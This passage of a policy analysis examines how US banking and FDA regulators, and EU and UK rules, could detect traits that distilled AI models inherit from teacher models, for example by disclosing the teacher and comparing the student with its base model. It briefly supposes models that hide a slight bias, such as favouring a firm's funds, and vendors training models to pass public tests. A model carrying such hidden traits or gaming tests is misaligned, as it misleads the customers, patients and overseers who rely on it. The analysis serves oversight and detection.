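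The guidance may still cover a distilled classifier. The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates, and the OCC has since confirmed that the guidance's principles apply to AI that is neither generative nor agentic. DistilRoBERTa, the small distilled model that labelled financial sentences in Hadj Kacem and colleagues' study, would probably qualify if a bank relied on its scores, but a generative chat model doing the same job probably would not, even if both had learned the labels from the same teacher.

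Supervisors also cannot enforce the guidance. The bulletin states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". KPMG's *Model Risk Management* notes that supervisors can still act on violations of law, or on unsafe practices that stem from poor management of model risk. Supervisors could therefore act against a bank whose student model illegally discriminated against borrowers, but someone would first have to discover the discrimination. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets, although a small bank that buys a ready-made assistant may know less about its origins than a large bank that builds its own.

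The part on vendors is the most relevant to distillation. According to *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, the principles still apply when a bank cannot validate a vendor's model or get the information it requests from the developer. So if a vendor refuses to name the teacher model, the bank must still manage the risk, but it does not have to reject the product.

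Orrick adds that if a vendor has customised a model for a bank, the bank's validation should document, justify and evaluate the adjustments. The obvious way to evaluate distillation is to compare the student with its base model. A bank could cite the guidance when asking its vendor for that comparison, even for a generative model outside the guidance's formal scope.

The agencies said in April that they would soon publish a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. A 9 July note from the consultancy CRA, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), still described the request as planned, and the agencies do not appear to have published it since.

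### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), which introduced a framework to help examiners evaluate how banks use super intelligence in ordinary business. The OCC took the term from a recent executive order and uses it for everything US law previously called artificial intelligence, regardless of ability, so a small student model that sorts customer messages counts.

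The framework is a resource for examiners and creates no duties for banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. A bank can still use it to learn what an examiner may ask.

The OCC's main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, however simple or sophisticated the technology. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This principle works for traits like the deletion habit in Dang and colleagues' experiment, but less well for a slight bias. A student that only drafts investment letters for staff to approve might be rated low-risk and get little testing, yet a small slant across 100,000 letters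 could cost customers more than one mistaken payment.

The framework has 16 components. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), another law firm's summary, describes most of them as things a bank "may" do. The middle column below follows that summary, and the last column lists what a bank would need to add to find an inherited trait.

| Component | What a bank may do | What it would need to add |
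|---|---|---|
| Purpose and permitted use | Record what the system is for and link this to its provenance in an inventory | The names of the base model and the teacher |
| Data governance | Consider the quality and lineage of data, including synthetic data | A record of which model wrote each training answer |
| Model risk management | Adapt validation to the system's consequences, rate of change and reliance on third-party models | A comparison of the student with its base model and teacher |
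| Performance monitoring | Track average performance and rare events that could cause material harm | A reference model that answers the same questions |
| Testing | Match the rigour and independence of tests to the importance of the use | Matched pairs for traits already known in the teacher |

Provenance is the most promising item because it is also one of the factors for classifying a system's risk. But a bank could interpret it narrowly. For example, the vendor of FinRAG-12B could truthfully give its provenance as Google's Gemma 3 with further training, which would identify the base model but not the model that wrote the synthetic answers in its training data. Morrison Foerster's account of these components mentions neither distillation nor teacher models, so it would be up to the examiner to ask about them.

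The OCC's advice on monitoring also leaves a gap, because a bank could track both average performance and rare events that cause serious harm and still miss a student that slightly favoured Northgate's funds. Average performance could look normal because each recommendation would be defensible, and none would cause serious harm.

The OCC groups vendor risk with testing, documentation and internal audit under the heading of evidence that controls continue to work. An examiner applying this grouping would want a vendor's test results as well as its contract. For a distilled model, those results should include the base model's scores on the same tests.

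### What examiners are already asking

Supervisors have begun asking about AI without waiting for formal guidance. PYMNTS reported in June that they had started to do so in routine examinations, two months after leaving generative AI out of the model risk guidance. By October the questions had become more specific. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said that US regulators were asking banks whether they used Chinese-developed technology and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems.

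The question about Chinese technology is the closest any reported examination has come to asking about a model's origins, but the answer can be misleading for a distilled model. CTGT trained its student, an OpenAI model, on hints from DeepSeek. A bank running it might answer no, because the base model is American. The home-care agent was trained from an Alibaba base model with an OpenAI teacher, so its user would probably answer yes. Examiners concerned about censorship would need to ask about both the teacher and the base model. Even then, the country of origin would only suggest what to test, since CTGT found no inherited censorship on its political questions.

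*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the state agencies' umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners to use. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, so this playbook may reach many small institutions that the April guidance was not mainly written for. Requests for documents could be more useful than general questions about governance if they covered the vendor's training records, because a bank that had never seen those records would at least learn that they were missing.

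Rules on vendors may also change. Four federal agencies proposed new guidance on third-party risk management on 11 September (Federal Reserve, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026) and were still collecting comments two months later (Federal Reserve, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026). Vendor checks that follow the chain of contracts would still miss a teacher model whose outputs reached the student through a public dataset. Asking vendors to list every model whose outputs they trained on would catch such a teacher, provided the dataset's publisher had named it.

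### The FDA's discussion paper

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is at an earlier stage. On 18 August 2026 its device centre published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, with 26 questions for the public to answer by 19 October. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the discussion paper is not draft guidance and sets no expectations about evidence. The FDA also left open whether it has the legal power to do everything the discussion paper covers.

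Many hospital uses of language models may fall outside the FDA's regulation of medical devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA did not explain which generative functions count as medical devices. A student model that summarises records might not count, even if it described men's pain more fully than women's.

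For functions that do count as devices, the FDA would grade risk by how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output are. It is considering a testing approach based on how doctors qualify. The manufacturer would first test the finished device on reusable sets of questions covering clinical knowledge, analysis, safety, communication and how well its abilities carry over to new situations. It would then confirm the results with clinical evidence. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists the options for this second stage as past cases, simulated patients, clinicians' judgements, prospective studies and shadow deployment, in which the device runs in a live workflow without affecting care.

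The comparison with doctors is useful but incomplete, because a medical licence depends on where a doctor trained as well as on exam results. The closest equivalent for a student model is the identity of its teacher. The first stage would also share the weaknesses of other benchmarks.

Shadow deployment could detect inherited faults much more reliably if manufacturers ran the base model alongside the device. Suppose a triage device handles 2,000 shadow cases and an inherited fault affects 1 in 1,000. The fault has an 86% chance of occurring at least once, but clinicians who review a random 100 cases have only a 9.5% chance of seeing it. If the base model handled the same cases and assigned a different urgency level in 120 of them, clinicians could review those 120 instead and see every case in which distillation had changed the urgency level, for about the same amount of work. They would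 still need a random sample to find faults that the device shared with its base model.

Lenz criticises the FDA for not discussing how manufacturers should set the criteria a device has to meet, a step that arguably should come before choosing a test. This matters for inherited traits because a comparison produces a number, such as a 2-point difference in urgency between two patient groups, and someone has to decide whether that difference is acceptable. A manufacturer that sets its criteria after seeing the result will be tempted to accept whatever it finds. The FDA has also asked for advice on sample sizes.

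### Monitoring afterwards and outside models

The FDA asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Arnold & Porter list possible forms of monitoring, including repeated benchmarking, clinicians' review of samples, and checks for worsening performance or drift. This exchange would often be a bad one for inherited traits, because drift checks and repeated benchmarks tend to miss a trait that was present at launch. It would make more sense if monitoring included a reference model. Lenz writes that the FDA's device centre has suggested similar exchanges before but has been reluctant to make them.

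Covington reports that the paper makes the manufacturer responsible for evaluating the finished device, not just the foundation model (the general-purpose model) inside it. The finished device is the right thing to test because a student model can behave unlike both its teacher and its base model. The FDA also asked how manufacturers should detect changes that another company makes to a foundation model, and suggested contracts and technical controls.

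Distillation makes regulators' question about changes harder to answer. Updating the teacher doesn't change an existing student's weights, so the device on sale is unaffected. But if the manufacturer later distils a new version through the same online service, it may unknowingly use a different teacher. Recording the teacher's exact version and keeping its answers for each training run would let the manufacturer detect that change.

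The proposed master files would let a foundation model's developer give the FDA confidential information about the model. With the developer's permission, a device maker could refer to the file in its own application. The scheme suits a device that contains another company's model. It may not cover a teacher model, because no part of the teacher is in the finished device. A developer whose model became a teacher through a public dataset may not know that the device exists, and would have little reason to file anything. If the FDA goes ahead, it could make the scheme more useful by asking device makers to name their models' teachers, even those without a master file.

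A separate FDA document, published as a draft in January 2025, covers AI devices over their whole life, including bias, transparency and monitoring after launch. It was still not final in April 2026, when MedTech Dive (2026) reported that the agency was considering comments. Michelle Tarver, the head of the FDA's device centre, said that developers must train AI on data that reflects the patients it is meant for. Distillation makes this harder to judge, because vignettes written by a language model, like those in the training data for Aljohani and colleagues' triage model, can match a hospital's patients in age and sex while reflecting the language model's assumptions about how such patients describe their symptoms.

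### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU has binding rules, but the most relevant ones do not yet apply. The AI Act's high-risk uses include assessing people's creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, and triaging emergency patients. RiskTemplate's *AI Risk & Governance*, from a seller of compliance templates, reports that a deal reached on 7 May 2026 postponed the duties for these uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Act's data rules for high-risk systems cover where training data came from and possible biases in it. Those rules could lead a provider to record which model wrote the data, but checking the text for bias would not reliably find a trait that passes through harmless-looking answers.

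In the UK, recent pressure on banks has been more about stability than bias. Anand and colleagues report that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank are pushing banks to improve their plans for recovering from AI-related disruption. A plan to switch quickly to another model would help only after someone has found a harmful trait in the current one.

### Principles or prescribed tests

The agencies' main argument for broad principles is that banks differ. The OCC's April bulletin says that a practice that works at one bank may be ineffective at another that has different risks or uses a model for a different purpose. Another reason for broad principles is the speed of change. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that AI is moving faster than existing validation methods were designed to handle, and that banks should build their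 controls around the risk instead of the wording of the guidance. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, similarly argues that examiners already have tools they can use to supervise AI.

The evidence on inherited traits supports part of this argument. A compulsory test would probably have to be public, so a vendor could train its model to pass. The test would also cover only the traits its designers had thought of. The best questions depend on the teacher model and on what the student model is used for, so a regulator cannot specify them in advance for every bank.

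Critics reply that principles give banks too little direction. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) complains that bankers have to work out for themselves how to handle AI, especially agentic AI. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), which represents retail banks, warned the White House's science office about barriers caused by a lack of regulatory clarity, in a comment that also covered AI from outside suppliers. On enforcement, Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat wants regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, because they could obstruct oversight of AI.

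For inherited traits, the bigger weakness of general principles is that a firm following them may never ask where its model came from. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* gives three first principles: know the risk, know where the output goes and know who is accountable. A bank could satisfy the last two without learning anything about the model's origins, and it may not recognise the risk if nobody has told it that traits can pass from a teacher model to its student.

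Most arguments against prescribed tests don't apply to a duty to disclose. A rule that vendors must name the base model, the teacher and the source of any synthetic training data would not become outdated as models improved, and a vendor could not train its model to pass it. Complying would take little work if the distiller had kept records. With this information, a bank could look up what others had found in the teacher and choose its own matched pairs. Some vendors would object that their training methods are trade secrets. A regulator could partly address this by letting them disclose the names to customers in confidence. Other vendors would not know the names because they had bought the student from another company or used a dataset of unknown authorship. A bank could treat this as a reason for more testing before it let the model handle customers' money.
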